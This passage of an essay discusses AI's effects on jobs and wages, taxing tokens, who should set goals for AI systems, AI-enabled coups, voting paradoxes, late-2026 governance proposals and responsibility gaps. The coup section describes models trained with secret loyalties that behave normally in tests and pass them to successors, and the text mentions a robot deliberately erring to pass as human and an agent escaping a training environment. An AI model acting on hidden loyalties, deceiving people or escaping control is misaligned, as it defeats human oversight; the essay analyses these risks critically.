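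Restrepo also acknowledges that the zone without AI would need land and energy, and might have to outbid data centres for them. He expects AI to help expand the supply of both. His result also concerns the total across workers, so some could lose even if others gained more.

How suddenly people lose income depends on what limits automation. If compute is scarce, employers automate a task only when doing so becomes worth the cost, and workers move gradually to other tasks. If compute is plentiful and the difficulty is working out how to automate a task, a breakthrough can cut wages abruptly. In that case, people with the last skill that AI lacks would earn a large premium until AI acquired it.

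### Reasons people might still have work

The best-known argument for lasting human work is comparative advantage, the principle that two countries gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Suppose a data centre could use the same compute to do $100 worth of drug research or to replace an hour of bookkeeping that a person would do for $30. Its owner should choose the research and leave the bookkeeping to the person. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, apply this to the common comparison of people with ants. Even an AI so capable that people were like ants to it might trade with them, because it would have better uses for its own time.

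The argument from comparative advantage works only while compute is scarce. As owners buy more compute, they run out of research worth $100 an hour and start using compute for bookkeeping too. Restrepo points out that a very large country can produce both goods and so set their prices, and AI would be the large country. Comparative advantage still gives people work in that case, but it doesn't guarantee that the pay will cover food and rent.

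People might also keep bottleneck tasks, the ones that delay everything else, such as the final steps before a software release. These can pay very well for a time, but high pay also gives AI developers a reason to automate them. Bottlenecks protect workers only until AI can do them, and Restrepo's proof implies that they are the work an economy with enough compute is sure to automate.

Physical work has resisted automation partly because it takes so much computing. Finding a leak under an unfamiliar sink is harder for a machine than filling in a tax return. This protection would end if robots became cheap and capable, which both papers treat as a matter of time. It could also weaken before then. If AI replaced accountants and programmers but not plumbers, many of the displaced workers would retrain as plumbers, and plumbers' wages would fall.

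Some customers may want a person even if a machine does the job as well. Korinek and Suh call work that society reserves for people "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. Restrepo doubts that this preference would survive a large difference in quality. He imagines an AI therapist that knows its patient perfectly, never gets tired and is available at any hour, and he asks whether parents would deny a sick child the best medical AI because it lacked a human touch. Most would not, but in his examples people care mainly about the result. People who go to a friend's concert know that a recording would sound better, but they want to hear their friend play, which AI can't provide with any amount of compute.

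Services provided by people would still need buyers. If most income went to the owners of compute, the number of jobs for musicians and carers would depend largely on how those owners spent it, or on how much of it governments redistributed. Another danger is that robots could pass as human workers. Korinek and Suh suggest that a robot priest might perform imperfectly on purpose so that nobody would notice it was a robot.

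Governments could protect human work by law. Korinek and Suh simulate a government that slows automation to make wages grow as fast as possible. In their 20-year scenario, the government intervenes from year 14, and wages then keep growing instead of collapsing. This reduces output only slightly at first, but eventually the economy produces a tiny fraction of what full automation would have allowed. A country that made this choice alone would fall far behind the others.

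Of these possibilities, a lasting preference for human workers seems the most secure source of work, because better technology doesn't remove it. But it probably couldn't keep four billion people employed at good wages unless much of the income from machines reached customers who wanted to spend it on one another's work.

### Jobs in 2026

Employment figures show less hiring in some occupations but no general collapse. Call centres are among the clearest cases. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs, puts their worldwide headcount 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Headcount was lower than a year earlier in each of the latest eight quarters, and in no other quarter since 2009. In the middle-income countries the firm studied, call-centre jobs grew in step with other office jobs until ChatGPT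 appeared, then stalled or declined while the others kept growing.

A fall of 5.3% is small compared with the difference in cost. *Where Will Call Center Workers Go?*, a forum post, estimates that a person costs $2 to $10 a call and an AI agent will cost pennies. It attributes the slow change to technology that isn't good enough yet. Some companies dismissed their call-centre staff but soon hired people again, and customers strongly prefer talking to a person. This may be partly because a person can solve their problem, in which case the preference will weaken as AI improves.

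The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the trend from 2005 to 2019 would predict, according to a study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US cited in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers found that employers were hiring fewer people rather than dismissing more. They caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

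Young workers should be the first to suffer if companies stop hiring. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) examined payroll records from ADP, the largest American payroll software provider. After allowing for changes that affected whole firms, they found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell 16% in occupations where AI can do much of the work, relative to less exposed occupations. Experienced workers' employment held steady, and pay changed much less than the number of jobs.

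The three economists revised *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* in August 2026. According to *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese article about the update, a simpler measure of the same gap grew from about 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. The gap shrinks when the economists account for education, part of it began before generative AI was widely used, and it is larger in ADP's records than in some national surveys, so the 19% figure should not be read as the share of young people who lost their jobs to AI. The economists found no widespread job losses across the economy.

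In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found in American government survey data that unemployment among recent graduates did not jump in the summer of 2026, even when they counted people who wanted a job but were not looking for one. It also did not rise significantly compared with unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees.

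Both findings can be true. A graduate who can't get a programming job and becomes a shop assistant lowers employment in an exposed occupation without raising unemployment. That would fit the slower hiring Irwin and Brown describe, but neither study shows how many graduates have done this or what they lost by it.

A shortage of junior jobs could also harm joint management later. Beginners develop judgment by doing searches, first drafts and simple spreadsheets, as 冷眸 argues, and AI now does many of these tasks. A company that hires no juniors saves money now, but in ten years it may have trouble finding anyone experienced enough to check the AI's work.

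None of these studies measures the labour share, but the changes they report are too small to have moved it much. The 1.5 million missing jobs are about 1% of American employment. Even if the people who would have held them had found no other work and output had stayed the same, the labour share would be only about one percentage point lower. The labour share is therefore a poor early warning, though a change as large as the one Restrepo describes would be hard to miss.

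### Ways to spread the income

Suppose that income in a country averages $50,000 a person, with $30,000 from work and $20,000 from capital. AI then doubles the average to $100,000 but cuts labour's share of it from 60% to 20%. Income from work falls to $20,000 a person, and income from capital rises to $80,000. Someone who owns no capital and earns the average wage is a third poorer, even though the country is twice as rich. A payment of $10,000 a year would make up the loss.

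A country could combine public ownership and taxes, which raise money, with a basic income and guaranteed jobs, which pay it out.

| Method | What $10,000 a person would take in this example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared ownership of capital | A public fund that owns an eighth of all capital | Payments grow with the income from machines | The fund must first acquire the assets |
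| A 10% tax on AI use | $100,000 of taxable AI services a person, which is the entire national income | Can reach foreign companies | Raises little unless people spend a great deal on AI |
| Basic income | An equal payment to all, from a 12.5% tax on capital income, for example | Reaches people who can't work | Gives people money but nothing to do |
| Guaranteed jobs | A $50,000 job for one person in five | Gives workers an alternative to a bad employer | Needs enough useful work for people |

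Supporting people would be easier to afford than the fall in wages might suggest, because the country would be so much richer. Restrepo mentions two ways to do this, a universal income and treating compute as a public resource, like land, with everyone sharing the returns. Getting the owners of compute to agree is a harder problem, especially once they no longer need anybody's work.

Gene Sperling, who advised three American presidents on economic policy, argues for jobs over cash payments. Irwin and Brown report that he would use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in care, education and public services. He writes that "tighter job markets give workers options", including demanding better pay and conditions. This is an advantage over a basic income that is too small to live on, but it depends on there being enough work that people want other people to do. Otherwise, workers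 would probably realize that their guaranteed jobs were a basic income they had to show up to receive.

### A tax on tokens

The most detailed recent proposal for taxing AI use is the token tax in *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026). Tokens are the fragments of text, often parts of words, that language models read and write, and AI companies commonly bill for them. At a 10% tax rate, a company that charged $1 for tokens would owe the government 10 cents.

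Part of the purpose is to replace taxes on work. Irwin and colleagues quote a formula for the most that a government can raise by taxing labour, as a share of national income:

s ÷ (1 + εs),

where s is the labour share and ε measures how strongly taxable work responds to the tax. If ε is 0.5, the maximum falls from 46% of national income to 18% when the labour share falls from 60% to 20%. In the example country, which has also doubled its income, this is a loss of about a fifth in dollars.

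To collect the tax, the government would rely on the cloud company whose computers run the AI model. Checks are necessary because only the AI company sees everything the model does, so it can misreport the number of tokens. The cloud company would first try to verify the number without examining the model. If that failed, it would apply a standard rate based on typical use. As a last resort, it would audit the model with access to its inner workings.

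Taxing tokens would be difficult even with an honest count. Some languages need more tokens than others for the same sentence, so a single rate per token would tax them more heavily. Irwin and colleagues propose separate rates for different families of models. They list taxing people who run models on their own computers as an unsolved problem. Many customers also pay a flat monthly fee, so somebody would have to decide how much of it was for tokens.

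A bigger limitation is that the tax would apply only to final consumption. Irwin and colleagues exempt AI that one business buys from another, to avoid discouraging investment. A family that paid for an AI tutor would be taxed, but a hospital that replaced its purchasing officer with an AI agent would not. The token tax would therefore do little to remove machines' tax advantage over workers, which is the usual reason for taxing robots.

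Taxing business use at the same rate would hardly help the worker either. If the compute that replaces an hour of her work cost $4, a 10% tax would raise it to $4.40. Matching a $40 wage would take a 900% tax. A token tax makes more sense as one source of public money than as a way to save jobs. Its designers ask for research into it, including how much of the cost would fall on customers, and do not claim it is ready to use.

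### Countries without their own AI

Irwin and colleagues see another advantage in taxing tokens where people use them. A few countries have most of the advanced chips, and most leading AI companies are American or Chinese. These companies can also move their profits to places with low taxes. If Kenya taxed tokens sold to Kenyans, it would collect money even if the data centre were in Virginia.

But some countries will lose more from selling less work abroad than they gain from this as buyers of AI. If an American bank closes a call centre in Manila and has AI answer its American customers, the Philippines loses the wages and the taxes on them. Any tax on the tokens will go to the United States, because the customers are there.

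Call centres have been one of the more reliable routes into office work in poorer countries. Jobs exposed to automation are a small part of employment in these countries, but they include many of the entry-level office jobs that have given women and young people a start, according to International Labour Organization research cited by Revelio Labs. In the middle-income countries Revelio Labs studied, only 10.8% of call-centre workers who changed occupation reached better-paid fields such as technical support or software, where median pay was 7% to 13% higher. Half moved into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for lower pay.

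AI could also bring work to poorer countries. Fortune (2026) cites research finding that automatic translation on eBay raised international exports by 17.5%. The economist Emma Harrington told the magazine that countries can trade work more easily when language is less of a barrier. A bookkeeper in Senegal who speaks no English could serve a client in Texas. This opportunity may be temporary, since it would last only while she and the translation together cost less than an AI bookkeeper.

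So far, the slowdown in hiring is not concentrated in poor countries. A Goldman Sachs report found slower job growth since late 2022 in industries exposed to AI, most clearly in Germany, Australia and the United States, according to *신입사원·콜센터가 위험하다"···AI가 바꾼 선진국 고용 지형도* (이, 2026), a Korean news article. The decline in call-centre employment also began in rich countries. But rich countries have more capital income to tax when wages fall. A country that lost its export jobs and owned little compute could not fund a basic income by taxing its own citizens, and a public fund in California would have no obligation to pay them one.

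## Who would set the system's goals

Whether a public fund in California sent any money to Manila would depend on who set the fund's goals. Every other part of a global management system would also depend on who set its goals, because someone has to decide on trade-offs such as how much output to give up for a clean river. That could be the companies that own the AI models, a state, the public, or the AI systems themselves. Each would give its instructions in a different way, and some would be much harder to remove than others if they chose badly.

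### The companies that own the models

An AI company instructs its model mainly through training. Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a document on how their models should behave, and train the models to follow it. A hospital that rents a model can add its own instructions, and so can a nurse who uses it, but the AI company's rules take priority. The AI company could change millions of decisions in other organisations at once by editing a few paragraphs of its document and retraining the model.

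A company's board has the formal power to dismiss its leaders. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but almost all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Governments can also overrule a company. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, for national security reasons it did not define, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Customers can switch to another supplier if there is a good one.

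Companies are likely to set the system's goals badly because the people who pay for a model are often not the people it affects. When a landlord buys software to screen tenants, for example, the landlord is the customer and a rejected tenant has no contract with anyone. The main safeguard in the United States so far is a promise by AI companies. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page accord that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed at the White House on 29 September. It calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, but President Trump described it as only "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing".

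Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks companies can also push one another to behave better, which he calls a "Race to the Top" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in it. He concedes that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Another weakness is that it relies on companies competing for human recruits. If AI did nearly all the research, staff would lose this influence, along with the kind that brought Altman back.

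### One state or an alliance

A state can direct AI systems through laws, taxes, purchasing contracts or orders like the Commerce Department's. In a democracy, voters, courts and legislators can remove the state's leaders. An alliance adds another check because a member can leave, though leaving would be difficult for a country whose hospitals and tax offices relied on the alliance's AI models.

A state has little reason to care about foreigners. The Commerce Department's order applied to Canadians as well as Chinese. If one state directed the world's main AI systems, they would respond to a food shortage in Kenya only as much as that state's voters or rulers wanted. For the state's own citizens, the danger is that their leaders could use the systems to make themselves impossible to remove.

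### AI-enabled coups

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. When South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law in December 2024, many soldiers and police officers were slow to follow orders. Lawmakers got into the parliament building and voted to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this check on rulers.

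A head of state could seize power if the government replaced soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey the head of state. Each replacement might have a good military or financial reason, but the people replaced could no longer stall orders they objected to. Davidson and his co-authors note that the machines would not have to outnumber the rest of the army, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when other units did not intervene.

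A model's loyalty could also be secret. A few engineers might train a model to serve their chief executive in rare circumstances and behave normally in every test. If that model helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on, and the army might buy a later version without knowing about it. This becomes more plausible as AI does more of the work of developing AI, as is happening at Anthropic.

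Or a small group might have much better AI than everybody else. A company's strongest model is usually one it hasn't released. If the company's leaders could run a million copies of that model to plan strategy, find weaknesses in computer networks and design weapons, they might not need many human allies.

The three researchers propose that developers train models to refuse to help with coups, that outsiders test the models for hidden loyalties, and that no small group have sole access to the strongest ones. They also want military AI to obey the law instead of a particular person, and governments to buy from several suppliers. These measures seem sensible, but an AI system that refuses unlawful orders has to judge what is lawful. In a crisis, both sides may claim to be acting lawfully, and one could show the system a forged court ruling.

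This argument relies on scenarios, since no one has carried out such a coup. There is strong historical evidence that coups need people to cooperate, but it is much less certain that governments would replace enough of those people before putting any safeguards in place.

### States that live on oil

Leaders might not need a coup if the state gradually stopped depending on its citizens, as in the gradual disempowerment scenario. Irwin and colleagues compare a state that lived on taxes from AI with rentier states, which get most of their income from a resource such as oil instead of from their citizens' work. They claim that most people in rentier states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty because the state has no incentive to look after them. This was nearly true of Venezuela in its worst recent years, but it is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where average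 incomes are fairly high.

The comparison works better for political power than for poverty. Saudi citizens pay no tax on their salaries and cannot vote out their government. When protests spread through the Arab world in 2011, the king announced about $130 billion of spending on housing, jobs and benefits. He still had to keep people content, but he could do it without giving them a say in how they were governed.

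The political scientist Michael Ross tested the general claim in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. Countries that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for income and other differences. He suggested that oil revenue weakens the demand for representation by allowing low taxes and generous spending, and that it pays for larger security forces.

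Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in 2011. They followed countries over time, some from as early as 1800, and found no general tendency for a country to become less democratic as its resource income rose. In their view, Ross's comparison reflected older differences between countries. For example, a kingdom that found oil and remained a kingdom might have remained one without the oil.

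Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in 2014 that oil wealth did make dictatorships less likely to become democracies from the 1970s, when governments took over the industry. Before then, foreign companies kept much of the profit. If Ross and Andersen are right, the political effect depends on who collects the money, and it is clearest in countries that were not democratic to begin with. Norway was a stable democracy long before it found oil and has remained one.

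The Gulf states also show that people can do essential work without gaining influence. Roughly nine in ten residents of Qatar are foreigners, who do almost all the private-sector work but have no vote and can lose their right to stay. The citizens live well because the rulers want their support, even though the economy could mostly do without their work.

So an established democracy that came to live on AI revenue might be more like Norway than Saudi Arabia. But Norway taxes its citizens' work heavily and would stop functioning if they went on strike. Every state so far has depended on human work, whether by citizens or foreigners, so the evidence from oil states cannot show what a state that didn't need it would do.

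### Three blocs and no winner

The public could instruct the system by electing the government that directs it, by voting on its aims directly, or through an assembly that writes its rules. Voters could then reverse their mistakes at the next vote. But even if everyone votes honestly and the machines carry out the result perfectly, their votes may not combine into a single goal.

Suppose a country has three equally large blocs of voters, and the system needs to know whether to put growth, jobs or the environment first. The blocs rank the aims like this:

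- Bloc 1: growth, then jobs, then environment
- Bloc 2: jobs, then environment, then growth
- Bloc 3: environment, then growth, then jobs

Growth beats jobs by two to one because blocs 1 and 3 prefer it. Jobs beat the environment by the same margin, with the votes of blocs 1 and 2, but the environment also beats growth by that margin, with the votes of blocs 2 and 3. Whichever aim the system adopts, two-thirds of the voters would prefer the same alternative. The French mathematician Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

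Whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the winner. If the first vote is between growth and jobs, growth wins and then loses to the environment. If the first vote is between jobs and the environment, jobs win and then lose to growth, so an official who wanted growth could choose this order and get it without changing anybody's mind.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the trouble goes beyond majority voting. He considered any rule that turns people's rankings of three or more options into one consistent ranking for society, and set four modest requirements:

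- The rule works whatever rankings people have.
- If everybody prefers growth to jobs, society does too.
- Society's choice between growth and jobs depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

No rule can meet all four. Majority voting fails because it can go round in a circle. A scoring rule that gives two points for first place and one for second avoids circles, but then adding or removing the environment as an option can change whether growth or jobs comes out ahead. (With these three blocs, each aim gets three points, so scoring doesn't help anyway.)

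Voting cycles may not be very common. With three options and every ranking equally likely, a large electorate would produce a cycle about 9% of the time. Cycles are impossible if the options lie along a line, such as low to high spending, and everybody prefers whatever is closer to their own favourite. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that the middle voter's favourite then beats every other option in a head-to-head vote.

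But dividing money is especially prone to cycles. An equal split among three blocs loses to a plan that gives blocs 1 and 2 half each. Bloc 3 can then offer bloc 1 60% and keep 40%, which both prefer. Bloc 2, left with nothing, can then make one of them a better offer. Dividing the world's output would be a large part of a global management system's job.

### What a planner would maximise

Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only rankings. A planner like Parson's Max could get around it by also measuring how much each bloc gains or loses. It would combine these measurements with a welfare function, a formula that turns everybody's wellbeing into one score for society. Here are some invented measurements that fit the three blocs' rankings:

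| Aim put first | Bloc 1 | Bloc 2 | Bloc 3 | Sum | Lowest | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 100 | 10 | 60 | 170 | 10 | 60,000 |
| Jobs | 60 | 60 | 30 | 150 | 30 | 108,000 |
| Environment | 40 | 40 | 65 | 145 | 40 | 104,000 |

A planner that adds up the blocs' wellbeing chooses growth, while one that looks only at the worst-off bloc chooses the environment. A planner that multiplies the blocs' wellbeing together chooses jobs. Multiplying penalises inequality less severely than looking only at the worst-off. Economists and philosophers have defended all three formulas, and no calculation shows which is right.

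People could also dispute the units. If bloc 2's members convinced the planner that they feel everything twice as strongly, their wellbeing figures would double and the sum would favour jobs. So every bloc would have a reason to exaggerate. Better brain scans or behavioural data might expose some of this, but someone would still have to decide what counts as one unit of wellbeing.

Democracies mostly manage without a welfare function. They rely on rights that majorities can't easily override and on laws that different majorities passed at different times, often for inconsistent reasons. People and machines could run a system in a similar way, with different regions pursuing different aims. Specifying goals is hardest for a single planner with a single objective, because the planner needs an explicit formula for cases that a parliament could leave vague.

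### Attempts to ask the public

Several organisations have let the public write rules for AI on a small scale. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules a chatbot should follow. The participants proposed 1,127 statements and voted on one another's. About half of the resulting rules matched Anthropic's own. Anthropic trained a model on the public's rules and found it less biased across nine social categories than a model trained on its own rules, and equally good at language and mathematics.

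The project had little effect on Anthropic's products. When the company released its Claude 3 models in 2024, it said it had added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights. In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people worldwide about its own rules, found that they mostly agreed with the rules, and made some changes. In both cases, the company chose the questions and decided which answers to use.

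In spring 2024, when Belgium held the presidency of the EU's council, it convened an assembly of 60 people chosen by lot to discuss AI over three weekends. They gave their recommendations to politicians, who did not have to act on them. AI-mediated deliberation could let many more people take part, but a larger assembly would have no more authority unless a law gave it more.

Facebook once promised its users binding votes on its policies if at least 30% of them took part. In the last vote, in 2012, about 88% of voters opposed the company's proposed changes. But only about 670,000 people voted, far short of the roughly 300 million required, so Facebook went ahead with the changes, which included abolishing the votes.

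A worldwide assembly of a thousand people drawn evenly from the world's population would include about 180 Indians, 170 Chinese and 40 Americans. The United States seems very unlikely to give such a body control over American AI companies, and many of the Chinese members might not feel free to speak.

### Goals from the machines themselves

AI systems could end up setting the goals without anyone appointing or instructing them to do so. Their training gives them tendencies that developers only partly understand, and these could carry over or change as models help build their successors. In Asimov's fiction, the Machines came to set goals this way after deciding for themselves what was good for humanity.

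Some people would welcome this, because an AI system need not favour relatives, take bribes or fear losing an election. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested in 2004 that a very capable AI should aim at what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. This might resolve some disagreements, such as those over minimum wages, where people often disagree about the effects. But the three blocs could agree on every fact and still rank their aims differently, so the AI would have to choose a welfare function for them.

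The practical objection is that developers can't yet make a model reliably adopt the aims they choose. Britain's AI Security Institute told the prime minister in a letter of 29 November that there are "no known methods" for making a model consistently do what its developers intend (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). The institute also says there is no reliable proof that current safety methods will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

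People could remove an AI director by switching it off or retraining it, if they noticed a problem and could manage without it. But unlike a bad human ruler, who eventually dies, software can run indefinitely. This is a strong reason to limit AI systems to a narrow veto, such as refusing to help with a coup, and to let people choose the goals.

### The proposals of late 2026

By late November 2026, the leading AI companies were asking for limits. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all did so on the same day. The main proposals concern how powerful AI may become and who checks it. They would help people keep the ability to choose the system's goals, but they offer much less guidance on how to choose them.

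Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, propose limits on superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people. Their OpenAI essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, argues that AI should increase people's power over their own lives. Constantin (2026) explains the proposal in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. AI companies would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and relax that limit as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

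OpenAI suggests perplexity as a yardstick, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the word that actually comes next a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, and lower is better. Perplexity is precise and easy to compute, but it is a strange way to compare AI with people. In 2022, researchers at Redwood Research found that even small language models predicted the next piece of text better than people did. A model can also become much better at long tasks, through practice or better tools, without predicting text any better.

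As Constantin points out, the proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check that companies respect it, or any penalty for ignoring it. In September, after an agent escaped from a closed training environment, OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models. OpenAI says the pause set it back against its competitors, and it argues for shared rules because cautious companies otherwise fall behind. The boards in Critch's production web scenario had the same problem, since check-ins put their companies at a disadvantage.

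Amodei's plan relies on legislation. He wants companies to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and let evaluators work inside the company with much the same access as employees. He also wants speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself with no human involvement. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) adds that a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and that the government might be able to block training or releases. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

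David Sacks, a White House adviser, calls the plan regulatory capture, meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) makes a related point about an earlier essay by Amodei. Karpf agrees that competition for money makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and asks why the industry should be trusted to regulate itself.

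The charge has some merit. If Anthropic were three months ahead of a rival and each had to wait 75 days, Anthropic would still be three months ahead. Audit costs would also burden a small competitor more. But a wait that applies equally to everyone also lets a cautious company slow down without falling behind. And a law that let the government block Anthropic's training runs would be unlikely to favour Anthropic, unless the company expected to control the regulator.

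PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported in September that neither Trump nor Congress was rushing to act. Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) describes a "chilly reception" for the newer proposals outside Anthropic.

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants an international agreement, which he calls the Manchester Compact. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails. AI should do "what we want", and people should be able to tell when it goes wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks. The public should have good reason to believe that AI is a force for good and is out of the hands of bad actors. Britain plans to seek agreement during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group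 of large economies.

The second and third guardrails could become ordinary rules with deadlines and inspectors, but the first does not specify who "we" are. Burnham says elected governments should shape AI's future, but the G20 includes China and Saudi Arabia, and its agreements are not legally binding. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will prioritise an international agreement over a British AI law, although Parliament is pressing for stronger oversight at home. If the talks stall, Britain could have neither an international agreement nor its own AI law.

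### One world authority or several

Nobody is currently in overall charge of the world's rules for AI. In *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023) describe a patchwork of overlapping bodies. They cite a Council of Europe count of 166 AI initiatives by international organisations between 2015 and 2021, compared with 154 by national authorities. They argue that researchers should judge such arrangements by whether the people affected have a say and whether the results are fair. The Manchester Compact would have trouble meeting the first test, since most countries have no G20 seat of their own.

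Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, look for lessons in the history of trade and environmental treaties. A single authority can be very powerful. Negotiators of environmental treaties, for example, have avoided trade measures for fear of breaking World Trade Organization rules. A single body also prevents some contradictions. The treaty protecting the ozone layer encouraged the use of HFCs, which turned out to be potent greenhouse gases, and governments took decades to fix this. A poor country can also more easily afford to send experts to one organisation than to a dozen.

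But large agreements are slow. In 1947, 19 countries agreed on tariff cuts of 26% in 8 months. The trade talks that began in 1986 took 91 months to reach cuts of 38% among 125 parties. If a body took seven years to agree on a capability limit, the limit would apply to models that were no longer in use. Countries also have to choose between strict rules and wide membership. Negotiators weakened the legal obligations in the 2015 Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, but the United States later left.

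A central body also gives lobbyists a single target, although Cihon and colleagues point out that powerful countries and companies can also afford to send people to every meeting of a scattered system. A central body's failures are larger too, because people can't compare the results of a bad rule with those of other authorities' rules, and a coup at the top would capture the whole system.

There is a good case for one world authority with a short list of things to forbid, because a limit on dangerous AI works badly if one country can ignore it. The case for one authority over goals is much weaker. Each of the three blocs would do better in a region that put its favourite aim first than under a world vote that two of the three would want to overturn, as long as the regions agreed on matters that cross borders, such as pollution.

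Even a narrow authority could outlive its usefulness or start to expand its remit. Cihon and colleagues mention sunset clauses, under which a rule or body expires unless its members renew it. Opponents would then not have to assemble a majority to abolish it. But members could let the authority expire only if they had kept enough inspectors and engineers of their own to do its work.

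## Who would answer for the system's decisions

Even a system with well-chosen goals would sometimes do harm, and the people it harmed would want somebody to answer for it. To hold a person to account fairly, others usually have to show that she had some control over the decision and knew, or could have found out, what it might lead to. She should also have to explain the decision, and somebody must be able to impose a penalty, such as a fine or dismissal. A responsibility gap exists when a decision does harm and no person can fairly be held to account for it.

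Suppose a county's ambulance service uses two AI agents. One forecasts where the next emergency calls will come from, and the other uses the forecasts to propose moves for idle ambulances. A dispatcher approves or refuses each move, and the forecasting agent learns from her decisions. One night she approves a move that takes the only ambulance out of a village. A man there has a heart attack and dies before another ambulance arrives.

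All four conditions are only weakly met here. The dispatcher could have refused the move, but she approves 300 a night and had no reason to question this one. The engineers knew that the agents would sometimes leave a village uncovered, but not which village or when. If the man's widow asks for an explanation, the dispatcher can say only that the software recommended the move. Dismissing an AI agent would hardly count as a penalty. The county can dismiss the dispatcher, but she probably had less influence on the result than the people who designed and bought the software.

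### Four kinds of responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in a 2004 article about machines that learn. He thought society could either do without such machines or accept that nobody would be responsible for some of what they did. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that he had described only one of at least four gaps.

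A culpability gap opens when everyone involved has a good excuse. In this case, the dispatcher relied on a system that was usually right, the engineers could not have foreseen the death, and the county bought software that had passed its tests.

In a moral accountability gap, people can't explain their actions to one another. The widow wants to know why the ambulance left, though she may not want to blame the dispatcher. The dispatcher would like to tell her but doesn't know.

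Public accountability is the duty of public bodies to explain themselves to a public forum. If councillors ask why villages wait longer for ambulances than towns, part of the answer depends on a model owned by a private company, which may refuse to let them examine it.

The gap in active responsibility exists before anybody dies. The engineers cut the average response time, as their task required, but nobody thought it was their job to ask how this would affect the villages.

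Large organisations had these problems long before AI. Political scientists use the term "the problem of many hands" for cases where so many officials contribute to a decision that none of them seems responsible for it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think AI makes this worse by adding software whose reasoning is hard to follow. They also warn that closing one gap can leave the others open. For example, a law could make the software company pay the widow and still leave her without an explanation. Nor would anyone have to check on the villages just because the software explained every move. They want designers to plan the organisation together with the software, so that the people in it have the knowledge, ability and motivation to keep it in line with human reasons. The proposal is sensible, but they acknowledge that it is not yet worked out in detail.

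One objection is that the county can answer for choosing to install the software. It knew that some of the software's decisions would lead to deaths, so it is responsible for that choice even if nobody is to blame for the particular move. This seems right as long as the county had an alternative. It would be less convincing if every ambulance service used the same supplier and no one remembered how to dispatch ambulances without the software.

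### The Accountability Horizon

In *The Accountability Horizon*, Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) try to prove that responsibility gaps are unavoidable once AI agents become autonomous enough. They model people and AI agents as a network, with arrows showing who influences whom. Their result concerns loops that contain both people and AI. The ambulance service has such a loop, in which the forecasting agent influences the agent that proposes moves, that agent influences the dispatcher, and the dispatcher's approvals influence the forecasting agent.

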